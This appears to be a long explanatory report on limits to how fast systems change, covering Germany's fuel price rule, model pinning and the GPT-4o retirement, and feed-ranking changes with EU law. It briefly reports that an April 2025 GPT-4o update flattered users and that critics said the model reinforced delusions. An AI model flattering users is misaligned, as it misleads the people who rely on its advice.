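| Western Australia, since 2001 | Once a day, at 6 a.m. | Once a day, at 6 a.m. | All stations, the afternoon before |

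Germany based its rule on Austria's. *Austrian-style Gasoline Price Regulation* (Obradovits, 2014) studies the Austrian rule with a model of two stations and two periods, in which drivers can compare prices or wait. Because a price cannot rise between the periods, stations charge more in the first and less in the second. Their expected profit over both periods stays the same.

For example, suppose both stations would charge 1.80 euros all day without the rule, but 1.85 and then 1.75 with it. If half of the drivers buy in each period, drivers as a group still pay 1.80 on average, but some of them lose time waiting for the lower price when they would have preferred to buy early. The model predicts Germany's daily pattern well, but not the higher average margin.

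Becker, Pfeifer and Schweikert (2021) tested Austria's rule in *Price Effects of the Austrian Fuel Price Fixing Act*. They used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of places without the rule, to estimate what Austria's prices would have been without it. The German study lacks such a comparison. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* describes the Austrian evidence, including the 2021 study, as inconclusive, with no clear effect on average prices.

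Even a clear result from Austria might not carry over to Germany. Austria's public listing shows prices only for the cheaper half of stations, which gives stations an extra reason to cut prices. German apps show prices for every station.

Western Australia's scheme, FuelWatch, restricts price cuts as well as rises. Each station reports its next day's price by 2 p.m., the state publishes all the prices that afternoon, and each price then applies for 24 hours from 6 a.m. The rule limits how often prices can change and also gives drivers notice of each change. They can compare tomorrow's prices with today's and decide in the evening whether to fill up right away.

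The freeze also gives stations more reason to cut prices, because a Perth station that undercuts its neighbour keeps its advantage for a full day, while a German station can expect its neighbour to respond within minutes. All Perth stations also set their prices at the same time, and in Brown and MacKay's model this schedule removes the fast seller's advantage.

Prices in Perth still rose above the competitive level. In *Learning to Coordinate*, Byrne and de Roos (2019) used 15 years of daily prices for every station in the city and found that the large chains settled into a shared pattern over about three years. BP led with a price jump on Thursdays, the others followed, and all then cut their prices by about 2 cents a day until the next jump. Margins grew as the pattern took hold. The companies could coordinate without a secret agreement because everyone could see BP's experiments in the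 published prices.

FuelWatch was in force throughout those 15 years, so the study cannot show that the freeze caused the coordination, only that a limit on both rises and cuts does not prevent it. The German rule also has a fixed schedule and complete public prices, which make it easy for a company to signal and for others to follow.

### The push to abolish the rule

By September 2026, even ADAC, which wanted the rule abolished, acknowledged that it had considerably reduced the number of daily price changes, according to dpa-AFX's *ADAC fordert Abschaffung der 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen* (2026). ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) similarly concluded that drivers now know when to fill up, but that the hoped-for lower prices did not come.

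The rule has therefore made prices predictable, as intended. Apart from rare violations, a price shown on an app will not rise before the next noon, and the cheapest hours are the same every day. No study has shown that the rule lowered prices. The best available estimate suggests that petrol margins rose in the first two weeks, but its design cannot separate the rule's effect from those of other events in early April, and it provides no evidence about later weeks.

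The ministry's evaluation, due after April 2027, will be harder to do than the first study because two fuel tax cuts also affect pump prices, each by more than the rule's estimated effect. A two-month cut of about 17 cents a litre began on May 1, and the Bundesrat approved a three-month cut in late September, as the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Bundesrat gibt grünes Licht für neuen Tankrabatt* (2026) reported. A convincing evaluation would need hourly sales data, to answer the ministry's own objection, and a comparison with stations abroad.

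Opponents did not want to wait for it. Schleswig-Holstein brought the rule before the Bundesrat in September, according to dpa-AFX's *Kritik an Spritpreisregel* (2026). Less than a year earlier, the chamber had favoured examining the Austrian model. The Bundesrat cannot end the rule alone, because suspending it requires a government decree with the consent of both chambers, and abolishing it requires a new law.

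## Fixed model versions, notice periods and the removal of GPT-4o

Germany's noon rule limits an optimizer's outputs, but people who work or talk with a language model depend more on how it usually responds than on any single output. The way it responds can change whenever the provider replaces one version with another. Providers already limit such changes by letting some customers stay on a fixed version and by announcing in advance when they will retire it.

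### Dated versions, moving names and chat products

Suppose a dental practice has software that answers patients' emails with a model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The software sends each email through OpenAI's API, an interface that lets other programs use OpenAI's models, and has to specify which model to use.

If the developer enters "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", every email goes to the version of GPT-4o dated November 20, 2024, until OpenAI shuts it down. A dated copy like this is called a pinned version.

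If the developer enters "chat-latest", the emails go to whichever model is newest in ChatGPT. OpenAI regularly replaces the model behind this name and recommends other models for software in daily use. Google Cloud also has names that switch automatically to the latest stable version. In one of its lists, the switching name for Gemini 2.5 Pro is the same as the name of the fixed version, so a developer could not tell from the name alone whether the model might change.

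OpenAI decides which models ChatGPT users can choose and for how long. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, about four months after the date of its API version. OpenAI plans to keep that API version available until April 1, 2027, so developers would get the model for about a year longer than ChatGPT users.

### What can change around a pinned version

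Pinning fixes a model's weights, the numbers that training produced. The answer a user gets also depends on several things outside the weights.

One is the system instructions, text that the model receives before the user's first message. The dental practice writes its own, but OpenAI writes them for ChatGPT, and a new line such as "keep answers short" would make the same model seem colder the next morning. Safety filters are separate programs that check messages, and a stricter one could start blocking questions about painkiller doses that the practice's software used to answer. Routing decides which model receives a message, so a user who has selected one model may get an answer from another.

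Providers can also remove settings that developers rely on. Many developers set a low "temperature", which makes answers more repeatable by reducing the role of chance in the choice of words. According to *Model deprecations* by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the version of its API dated October 21, 2026 returns an error if a request includes this setting. Earlier versions of the API still accept it for older models. A developer who wants to keep everything the same therefore has to keep using the same API version as well as the same model.

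### GPT-4o's 641 days in ChatGPT

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024 and retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) counts 641 days between the two dates, 451 of them with GPT-4o as the default model.

GPT-4o changed several times in that period under the same name. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model's answers too flattering, then withdrew it. A flattering model might praise a user's plan to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant. Users may not report this kind of fault, because each answer is pleasant to read. If OpenAI had been required to give a month's notice of every change, users would have had the flattering version for another month.

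On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users without warning. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed course within 24 hours, after protests. Nairametrics (2026) reports that the company restored the model for paying subscribers and that chief executive Sam Altman promised them ample notice of any future retirement.

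In September 2025, soon after restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a different model, regardless of which model the user had selected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed later that month that the switch could happen in the middle of a chat. People who valued GPT-4o for emotional conversations could therefore be switched to another model during those conversations, even though they could still select GPT-4o.

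OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement on January 29, 2026, 15 days before it took effect. OpenAI (2026) gave two reasons: newer models now had the warmth and creative abilities that users had missed, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) calculated that 0.1% could be about 100,000 people. The percentage understates demand because free users could not choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option.

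In the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), campaigners accused OpenAI of breaking its promise of notice. The company treated different groups of GPT-4o users very differently, as the dates in OpenAI's *Deprecations* and its later list of retirements show:

| Who used GPT-4o | Announcement | End of access | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users, first removal | August 7, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | None |
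| ChatGPT users, final removal | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
| Developers on "chatgpt-4o-latest" | November 18, 2025 | February 17, 2026 | 91 days |
| Developers on the May 2024 version | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 | 184 days |
| Developers on the August and November 2024 versions | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 92 days |

Businesses and universities could also keep GPT-4o until April 3, 2026 in their custom GPTs, which are chatbots with instructions written by the customer.

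The notice period in the last row appears to be shorter than OpenAI's own policy allows. The company promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster retirement. It gave about three months for these versions and named no such concern in its list.

Pinning did not help people who wanted the GPT-4o they knew from ChatGPT in 2025. That March, OpenAI said it planned to release the improved ChatGPT version as a dated model. Wu notes that it never did, so the newest pinned version still dates from November 2024. In the forum thread *GPT4o: The right to continuity*, a developer asked for a frozen copy because the 2024 versions were "clearly not the same". The developer had built an app with long-term memory on a model name whose underlying version kept changing.

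### What the protesters wanted

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied the first wave of protest. Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o, posted by 381 accounts on the social network X from August 6 to 14, 2025. Two researchers coded all of them by hand.

About 13% of the posts described relying on GPT-4o for work and 27% described attachment to it, with 6% describing both. One user called the loss of the model without notice "a huge blow to business". Another, who had given the model a name, regretted not being able to say goodbye.

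Lai also tested whether the loss of choice made people protest in terms of rights. In an automated word search, terms about rights, consent or fair treatment appeared in 28% of posts that also contained words about lost choice and in 15% of the others. Expressions of grief showed no such link.

Most of the difference comes from 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed". About half of these also used the language of rights. In 41 posts that mentioned a removed choice in milder words, the share was 15%, the same as elsewhere. The finding fits Lai's view that coercion turned private disappointment into a political demand, but people who already think in terms of rights may be more likely to write "forced". The study cannot show that an optional switch would have prevented the protest.

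Wu's study covers a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted them into categories that Wu had defined. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, 27,560 made a specific demand, and some made several:

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| Explanations and accountability from OpenAI | 46% |
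| Keeping or restoring GPT-4o | 42% |
| An end to rerouting, restrictions and similar changes | 21% |
| More control for users over which model they get | 20% |
| An end to the stigma attached to GPT-4o's users | 13% |
| Recognition of the rights or welfare of users or AI | 12% |
| A fair transition, such as more notice or a better replacement | 12% |
| Long-term preservation, such as publishing the weights | 4% |
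| Compensation | 1% |

These percentages are rough. Wu has checked the sorting of people's reasons, using one human coder and a sample of 200 posts, but not yet the sorting of their demands.

Neither sample represents GPT-4o's users, let alone ChatGPT's. Both researchers searched for a campaign hashtag, which people who were content with the new model had no reason to use, and the average account in Wu's data posted about ten times. The studies are better evidence of what campaigners wanted than of how many people agreed with them. Wu's table suggests that a longer notice period alone would have satisfied few campaigners, because far more asked OpenAI to keep the model or to explain itself.

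### Software that worked worse after a change of version

Developers have reported losses that are easier to quantify. In the 2026 forum thread *Realtime regression in non-English production voice agents*, a company that runs telephone assistants in Romanian described trying to switch from a pinned October 2025 voice model. It said it had chosen that version after thousands of hours of testing.

In April 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut the version down on July 23 and named gpt-realtime-mini as the replacement. In a test, the replacement told a patient that a clinic had a neurology department, although the clinic had none and the information given to the model did not mention one. The company said that the pinned version had not made this kind of mistake. A more capable voice model cost about three times as much, and the company said it could not pass the extra cost on to its customers.

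On July 20, three days before the pinned version ended, OpenAI announced that it would also retire the replacement, gpt-realtime-mini, in January 2027. A company that had followed the advice would have had to move again within six months.

The maker of a scheduling program posted test results in another 2026 thread, *Gpt-realtime now shows "Deprecated"*. The program turns spoken commands, such as a request to move a shift to Tuesday, into precise calendar instructions.

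| Model | Commands handled correctly |
|---|---|
| gpt-realtime, version of August 2025 | 98–100% |
| gpt-realtime-1.5 | about 75% |
| gpt-realtime-2 | 0–20% |

The slowest responses also went from about 6 seconds to 14. A second developer in the thread reported that a newer model read its own stage directions aloud during sales calls, for example announcing that it was moving on to the identity check. Switching back to the old version fixed the calls at once, which is good evidence that the model change caused the fault.

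The figures probably overstate how much worse the new models are. Both teams had written their instructions for the old version and adjusted them until it did well, so any other model would start at a disadvantage. The scheduling company did not say how many commands it tested. Developers who switched without trouble also have little reason to post about it.

Some complaints are even weaker evidence. In *Feedback on Deprecation of ChatGPT-4o Feb 17, 2026 API Endpoint*, a developer reported more refusals and less varied wording from newer models, but someone replied disputing several of the post's statements. The stronger reports do establish that newer models can have negative flips, which are failures at narrow tasks that their predecessors performed reliably.

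### Retirement policies at three providers

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | At least 6 months for general models and 3 months for specialized and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews | At least 60 days for publicly released models | In 2026, about 2 months for image models and 3 weeks for preview video models |
| Fixed versions | Dated versions in the API | Dated versions up to Claude 4.5, numbered versions since | Numbered stable versions, alongside names that update automatically |
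| Earliest end date | None until OpenAI announces a retirement | Published while the model is active, usually a year after release | A year after release for Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| After retirement | Requests fail, but some developers can arrange dedicated capacity | Requests fail, with an exception for Claude Opus 3; Anthropic keeps the weights | Customers must move to a newer version |

The entries for Google describe particular cases. Google Cloud listed a retirement date of September 24, 2025 for a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash released exactly a year earlier, and closed it to new projects before that date. Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that tracks Google's documentation, recorded that Google announced the image models' shutdown on June 15, 2026 and set it for August 17. It also found that, around September 30, Google added an October 22 shutdown date for the preview video models.

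Anthropic gives 60 days' notice before retiring a model, which is shorter than OpenAI's six months, but it also tells customers the earliest date the model could be retired. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, came out on November 9, 2026, and Anthropic has said it will not retire the model before November 9, 2027. A clinic that needs four months to test a model can therefore work out in advance whether the effort is worthwhile. With OpenAI, the clinic can always count on six months' notice, but it cannot know whether the model will last two years or whether OpenAI will announce its retirement next week.

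Anthropic's notice periods have also become shorter. In January 2025, it gave Claude 2 users six months' notice. For all five retirements with a fixed date that it announced in 2026, it gave 60 to 62 days.

### Why providers withdraw old models

Every model a company offers takes up computer chips, even when few people use it. Häggström's *On model weight preservation* quotes Anthropic as saying that the cost of keeping models publicly available grows "roughly linearly" with their number.

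For a single popular model, this cost need not be high, and subscriptions could cover it. If an old model needs 16 chips on standby at $3 an hour each, that comes to about $420,000 a year, or roughly $4 for each of 100,000 users, plus the cost of answering their messages.

The argument is stronger for a long list of models with few users each, and OpenAI's list of pending retirements alone has more than 30 entries. Chips are also scarce. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones, so the company has to weigh keeping an old model against other uses of the same chips. OpenAI's offer of dedicated capacity makes the customers who want an old version pay to keep it running, which is fair but too expensive for an individual subscriber.

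Security is another difficulty, because no provider can promise both never to change a version and to repair every weakness in it. Suppose someone discovers a sentence that makes the dental practice's pinned model reveal other patients' appointments. If the provider retrains the model, the practice no longer has the version it tested. Adding a filter leaves the weights the same but changes some answers. If the provider does neither, the practice's patients remain at risk.

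Some critics thought GPT-4o itself was harmful. One, cited by VentureBeat, argued that it flattered users, mirrored their emotions and reinforced delusions, and that the campaign to save it was evidence of the problem. The claims about the model's behaviour can be tested, but the claim about the campaign is weaker because it would count any defence of the model as a symptom, including complaints from people who used it for routine work such as editing invoices.

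In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) ran 14 scripted conversations, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness, five times each with GPT-4o and two newer models. A language model scored every answer from 1 to 10 against criteria based on clinical psychology.

| Average score | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
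| Avoiding harmful advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

The difference in empathy was too small to distinguish from chance. The difference in recognizing crises was largest when a minor began to talk about self-harm. GPT-4o scored 3.6 early in that conversation, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. In the conversation about panic attacks, the newer model did worse at avoiding harmful advice, scoring 7.64 against GPT-4o's 9.68.

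These results support a safety reason for changing how ChatGPT handled crises, but they do not show whether users were wrong about the loss of warmth. The criteria for empathy may miss stylistic qualities that people notice. GPT-5-mini is also one of the smaller models of its generation, and paying GPT-4o users received a different model as the replacement. If Keeman and Keeman used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o, it came from 2024 and differed from the version whose removal prompted the protests.

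OpenAI did not give harm as a reason in its January announcement. It also kept offering GPT-4o to developers for another eleven months, which would be hard to justify if the model were too dangerous for anyone to use. The company could argue that business software carries less risk than conversations with lonely people, and it did withdraw the later ChatGPT version from developers within days. But developers can also build companion apps with the older versions.

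Rerouting only the sensitive conversations was a narrower remedy than removing GPT-4o, because people could keep using it for other purposes. It was also much less visible to users, and about a fifth of the posts in Wu's data that made a demand objected to changes of this kind. To avoid both objections, a provider could reroute sensitive conversations and tell the user each time.

### What more notice can and cannot do

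A longer notice period helps people who can use the time. A novelist can finish a chapter with the same assistant, and a developer can rewrite instructions and compare the old and new models on real requests. Two weeks is very little time for this. OpenAI now gives that much notice for preview models, which it advises businesses not to rely on unless they can move quickly. More time might also have helped some attached users, such as the one who wanted to say goodbye.

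A notice period does not guarantee that users will have a suitable replacement. The Romanian company had three months' notice and knew from its first tests that the new model was worse for its purposes. Another three months would have helped only if OpenAI had released a better model at a similar price in that time.

The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. When OpenAI announced the end of GPT-5 in June 2026, it gave developers six months. In the summer it recommended moving to GPT-5.6 Sol, but by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. A customer who spent August testing GPT-5.6 Sol might have had to start again in November with a month left. A minimum overlap between the old version and its final replacement would protect such customers better than a minimum notice period, because they need time when both are available.

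Staying on a pinned version longer also makes the eventual change larger. A developer who keeps the November 2024 version of GPT-4o until its last day will move directly to GPT-6 Luna, the replacement OpenAI recommends, and receive more than two years of changes at once. Testing each new version as it appears spreads out the work, but it brings back some of the regular disruption that pinning was meant to prevent.

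A long notice period is dangerous when a model is harming people. OpenAI's policy therefore allows faster retirement for safety or compliance, and any legal minimum would need a similar exception. Requiring providers to say publicly when they use the exception would make it harder to abuse. With such a rule, customers who lost GPT-4o after 92 days instead of six months could have learned whether safety was the reason.

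For users who want to keep a model, the more useful safeguard is the ability to reverse a retirement. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o within a day in August 2025 because it still had everything needed to run it. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and says it hopes to make old models available again one day. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*, still lets all paying users talk to it. In Wu's data, 42% of the posts that made a demand asked OpenAI for something similar, but Anthropic describes the continued access to Claude Opus 3 as an exception for one model.

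## Changes to the ranking of feeds and search results

Unlike a developer, who can keep using a dated version of a language model, people who read a social feed or sell through a search engine cannot keep an earlier version of its ranking. The parts of a ranking also change at very different speeds.

### Three speeds in one feed

Suppose someone opens a video app. The app's recommender, the software that chooses what each user sees, collects a few hundred clips. A trained model predicts how likely this user is to like, comment on or share each clip. A formula combines these predictions into one score per clip, and the app shows the highest-scoring clips first.

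| Part that changes | Typical time between changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of individual clips | Minutes | A clip rises because its first viewers shared it |
| The model's weights | Hours or days, sometimes less | The model learns that cup final clips are popular this week |
| The target | Years | The company decides that comments count for more than likes |

If the company froze only the model, it could still change the target overnight. If it froze only the target, the model could still learn that insults attract comments and show more insults. Freezing the scores would block both kinds of change, but users would see the same clips all day.

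Retraining less often also makes the predictions worse. *Monolith* (2022), a paper on a recommender built by TikTok's owner ByteDance, describes tests on a public set of advertising data. The more often the engineers copied newly learned weights into the model that served users, the better it separated ads that people clicked from ads they ignored. In a live test on an advertising model, continuous training also beat training in batches. These results show that the company would predict clicks less accurately on a slower schedule, but not whether users would be worse off.

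### Facebook's new target in January 2018

During 2017, Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less than before. That December, the company quickly drew up a plan to rank posts by a new measure, "meaningful social interactions", Metz reported for CNN Business from internal documents. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced the change on January 11, 2018, and Facebook began it the same day, according to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018).

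Zuckerberg said the aim was to improve users' well-being, and that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Facebook also made the change because engagement had fallen, according to internal documents described in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). In the new point system, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment was worth 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

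Suppose the model predicts that a holiday photo will get 60 likes and 2 long comments, and that a post attacking immigrants will get 20 likes and 15 long comments. If each like and comment counted for one point, the photo would win by 62 points to 35. Under the 2018 weights, the post attacking immigrants wins by 470 to 120. Only the weights differ, so a limit on retraining the model would not have prevented the reversal.

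Publishers lost traffic, as Facebook had warned. In the first half of 2018, traffic fell 13% from the previous six months at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News, 46% at Breitbart and 53% at Topix, a site for local forums. More than a dozen publishing executives told Hagey and Horwitz that, after years of shifting policies, the change convinced them they could no longer rely on Facebook for readers.

Some publishers and politicians also changed what they posted. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, wrote to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". Facebook's researchers reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team blamed the new ranking for its shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents brought the most engagement, and similar complaints came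 from Taiwan and India.

### How strong the evidence from Facebook is

The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour, and a party that becomes more hostile has an obvious reason to blame Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but that figure covers the 15 months after the autumn 2017 clashes over Catalan independence, which would have made Spanish politics angrier under any ranking. BuzzFeed had a financial interest in reversing the change.

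Facebook's own tests are better evidence, because they changed one part of the formula at a time. One part of the new formula favoured posts that were likely to attract comments or further shares after being reshared. In early tests, weakening this part for health and civic information reduced the spread of false content. This supports the researchers' view that the weight on reshares did harm, but it does not show how much of Europe's political anger came from Facebook. A company spokesman pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades.

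The change also had benefits. Users found posts from close friends and relatives more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. Tests in August 2018 showed that the new target slowed the decline in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day.

Facebook noticed the problems long before it corrected them:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2018 | Facebook starts using the new target |
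| Summer 2018 | Repeated surveys show that many users think their feeds have become worse |
| Autumn 2018 | Peretti complains to Facebook |
| April 2019 | Researchers report on the political parties, and a data scientist proposes limiting the spread of reshares |
| Spring 2020 | Facebook weakens the reshare component for health and civic information |
| April 2020 | An internal memo records Zuckerberg's reluctance to extend this if engagement would suffer |
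| August 2021 | Facebook announces wider tests that give less weight to likely comments and shares on political posts |

Detection took about half a year, but the first correction in the table came more than two years after the change. Facebook adjusted some other values in the meantime or soon after. By September 2020, an emoji reaction was worth 0 to 2 points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*.

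A frequency cap of one new target a year would have allowed everything Facebook did in January 2018. A step cap, which limits the size of each change, might have helped more. Facebook could have raised the value of a comment to 5 points, then waited to see how publishers and political parties reacted before raising it further. Each wait would have needed to last months, because parties need time to learn which posts succeed. The cap would also have slowed the repair, unless it exempted a return to earlier values.

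### Experiments that switched people's feeds

Researchers can avoid some of the weaknesses of the Facebook documents by changing the feeds of randomly chosen users. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) did this in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, with more than 20,000 consenting users on each of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. For three months, some users saw the newest posts first, and the others kept the usual ranking.

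People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not change measurably. A companion experiment that reduced reshared posts did not change attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, an interview with Guess.

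Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) found an effect on attitudes in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They recruited 1,256 users of the social network X during the 2024 American presidential campaign and used a browser extension to rerank their feeds for ten days. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic measures, and the extension moved these posts up in some feeds and down in others. People who saw fewer of them felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder.

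The two results are compatible. A chronological feed changes many things at once, and the increase in political content may offset the decrease in incivility. Piccardi and colleagues changed the ranking of only the posts most likely to affect how people feel about political opponents, and they measured the effect over days.

Neither experiment tests a speed limit, because both compare two different feeds rather than a fast and a slow change to the same feed. A test of speed would need one group that keeps the old feed, one that gets the new feed overnight and one that gets it in small steps over, say, two months. If the second and third groups ended up the same, slowing the change would only have postponed its effects.

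Experiments on individual users also miss the kind of harm that Facebook's researchers described. A Polish party writes for all its followers, so it has no reason to change its tone when an experiment changes a few thousand people's feeds. Rewarding reshares could therefore have made parties more negative even though showing readers fewer reshares did not change their opinions.

### A penalty for moving away from the old ranking

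A company can slow its ranking system by making change costly in the training objective. Suppose a feed has one top slot and fills it with either a family photo or an argument. The old ranking shows an argument 20% of the time. An argument earns a score of 2 and a photo earns 1, so a system that only maximizes the score would switch to arguments every time. With a penalty, it maximizes

$$\sum_a \text{new}(a)\cdot\text{score}(a)\;-\;\lambda \sum_a \text{new}(a)\,\log\frac{\text{new}(a)}{\text{old}(a)}$$

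Here old(*a*) and new(*a*) are the probabilities that the old and new rankings show item *a*. The left-hand sum is the average score. The right-hand sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The number λ sets how heavily the new ranking is penalized for differing from the old one. Developers of language models use the same kind of penalty to keep a model close to an earlier version during training.

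The best new ranking multiplies each old probability by $e^{\text{score}/\lambda}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The share of arguments rises from 20% to 40% with λ = 1, but only to 23% with λ = 5. The penalty works like a soft step cap, since a large enough gain in score can still justify a large move. If the company compares each new version only with the last one, the share keeps rising and passes 90% at the fourth update with λ = 1.

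Yesterday's ranking could not have included a post written this morning, so the post's old probability would be zero and the penalty for showing it would be infinite. The company therefore has to run the old ranking method on today's posts and compare the result with the new method's list. The penalty then limits how fast the ranking method changes, without restricting new posts.

The KL divergence does not measure how items differ in content, so replacing one cat video with another can increase it as much as replacing a news report with a conspiracy theory. An average over all users can also hide a large change for a small group, just as average accuracy can hide negative flips.

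### A penalty for changing the user

A ranking can change its users' preferences even if the ranking itself never changes and so has a KL penalty of zero. Someone who sees political quarrels every evening may come to prefer them to the cooking videos they used to watch. Such shifts are a case of performative prediction, and they can be profitable because a user with strong and predictable tastes is easier to please.

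Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose estimating how a new recommender would shift users' preferences before releasing it. They train a model on records of what past users saw and chose, so that it learns how preferences change in response to a feed. They then run the new recommender on simulated users and track how their preferences change.

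To judge the result, they compare it with shifts they consider safe. One baseline is the user's initial preferences. The other is the "natural" shift, meaning how preferences would develop if the recommender picked items at random. The training objective adds up three measures of engagement:

$$\text{by current preferences} + \nu_1\cdot\text{by initial preferences} + \nu_2\cdot\text{by natural preferences}$$

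The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the baselines count. Suppose a user values a cooking video at 5 and a quarrel at 1, and a year later values them at 1 and 6. Ten quarrels then score 60 points by the user's current preferences but only 10 by the initial ones. A recommender that must do well on both measures gains less from shifting the user's preferences from cooking videos to quarrels.

Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. They compared a recommender that maximizes only immediate engagement, one that maximizes engagement over the long term, and a long-term one trained with the three-part objective, with equal weights:

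| Engagement, measured by | Immediate | Long-term | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender pushed users towards a narrow range of tastes. What they then chose was worth nothing by their original standards. The penalty prevented most of this. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it was 30%, which a company that depends on advertising would be unlikely to accept voluntarily.

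The simulation shows that the method can work, but not that real feeds need it. The researchers designed the simulated users so that recommenders would be rewarded for manipulating them, and they trained the penalized recommender on the same measures they later used to evaluate it. A real company would also have to rely on estimated preferences. When the researchers did so, the penalized recommender still ranked above the unpenalized one, but the unpenalized one's estimated total was 7.17, while its true total was 3.36. A company that approved any recommender with an estimated total above 5 would have approved the unpenalized one.

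Choosing the baseline is harder than the mathematics. If the baseline is a user's initial preferences, the penalty applies even when a teenager who liked cartoons grows up to like chess. Using natural shifts, those that would occur under a random feed, allows for growth, but a random feed is not neutral. If most of an app's videos are about football, a random feed shows mostly football, and the "natural" user becomes a football fan. Carroll and colleagues would ideally use the choices of a person who could see and consider everything available, but nobody can collect such data. They accept that any list of safe shifts will leave out some harmless ones, so the method will also penalize changes that users would welcome.

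A penalty on distance from the old ranking slows the company's changes, including improvements, but does not limit the effects that a stable ranking has on people over the years. A penalty on shifts in users' preferences resembles a soft cumulative cap on the change in users, and it would allow a sudden new ranking that did not change their tastes.

### What EU law gives people who depend on a ranking

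Someone who sells candles through an online marketplace can lose most of her income if her products fall from third place to fortieth. The EU's Platform-to-Business (P2B) Regulation, 2019/1150, gives such sellers some protection. Article 3 requires a platform to give its business customers at least 15 days' notice before it changes its terms and conditions, with exceptions such as urgent threats to security. The notice period must be longer if business customers need more time to adapt.

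Article 5 requires the terms to name the main parameters that determine the ranking and explain their relative importance. Search engines must publish a similar description and keep it up to date, but they don't have to announce changes in advance.

A marketplace that ranks candles by price, delivery time and reviews has to change its terms and give sellers 15 days' notice if it adds the return rate as a main parameter. If it retrains its model on the same parameters, a seller can drop to fortieth place overnight without notice, because the description in the terms is still correct. Even when sellers get notice, nothing limits how far they can drop.

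Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to also explain to ordinary users, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommenders and any options for changing them. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling the user. If that option is a chronological feed, it is close to a pinned version, because a new model or target does not affect it. None of these articles limits how often or how far a platform may change its ranking.

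The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a proposal to simplify EU digital law, would repeal the entire P2B Regulation. The proposal does not list the Digital Services Act among the laws it would amend or repeal. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, points out that repeal would cause problems for the Digital Markets Act, which relies on the P2B Regulation to define services such as search engines.

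Several member states objected to the repeal. In April 2026, the presidency of the Council, where national governments negotiate, proposed that the articles on terms, ranking, unequal treatment and enforcement stay in force indefinitely, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). In June, the presidency kept this compromise and added a review every three years, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026).

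The governments agreed on their negotiating position for the whole package on October 21. The European Parliament had not yet adopted its own, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). The existing P2B rules therefore still apply.

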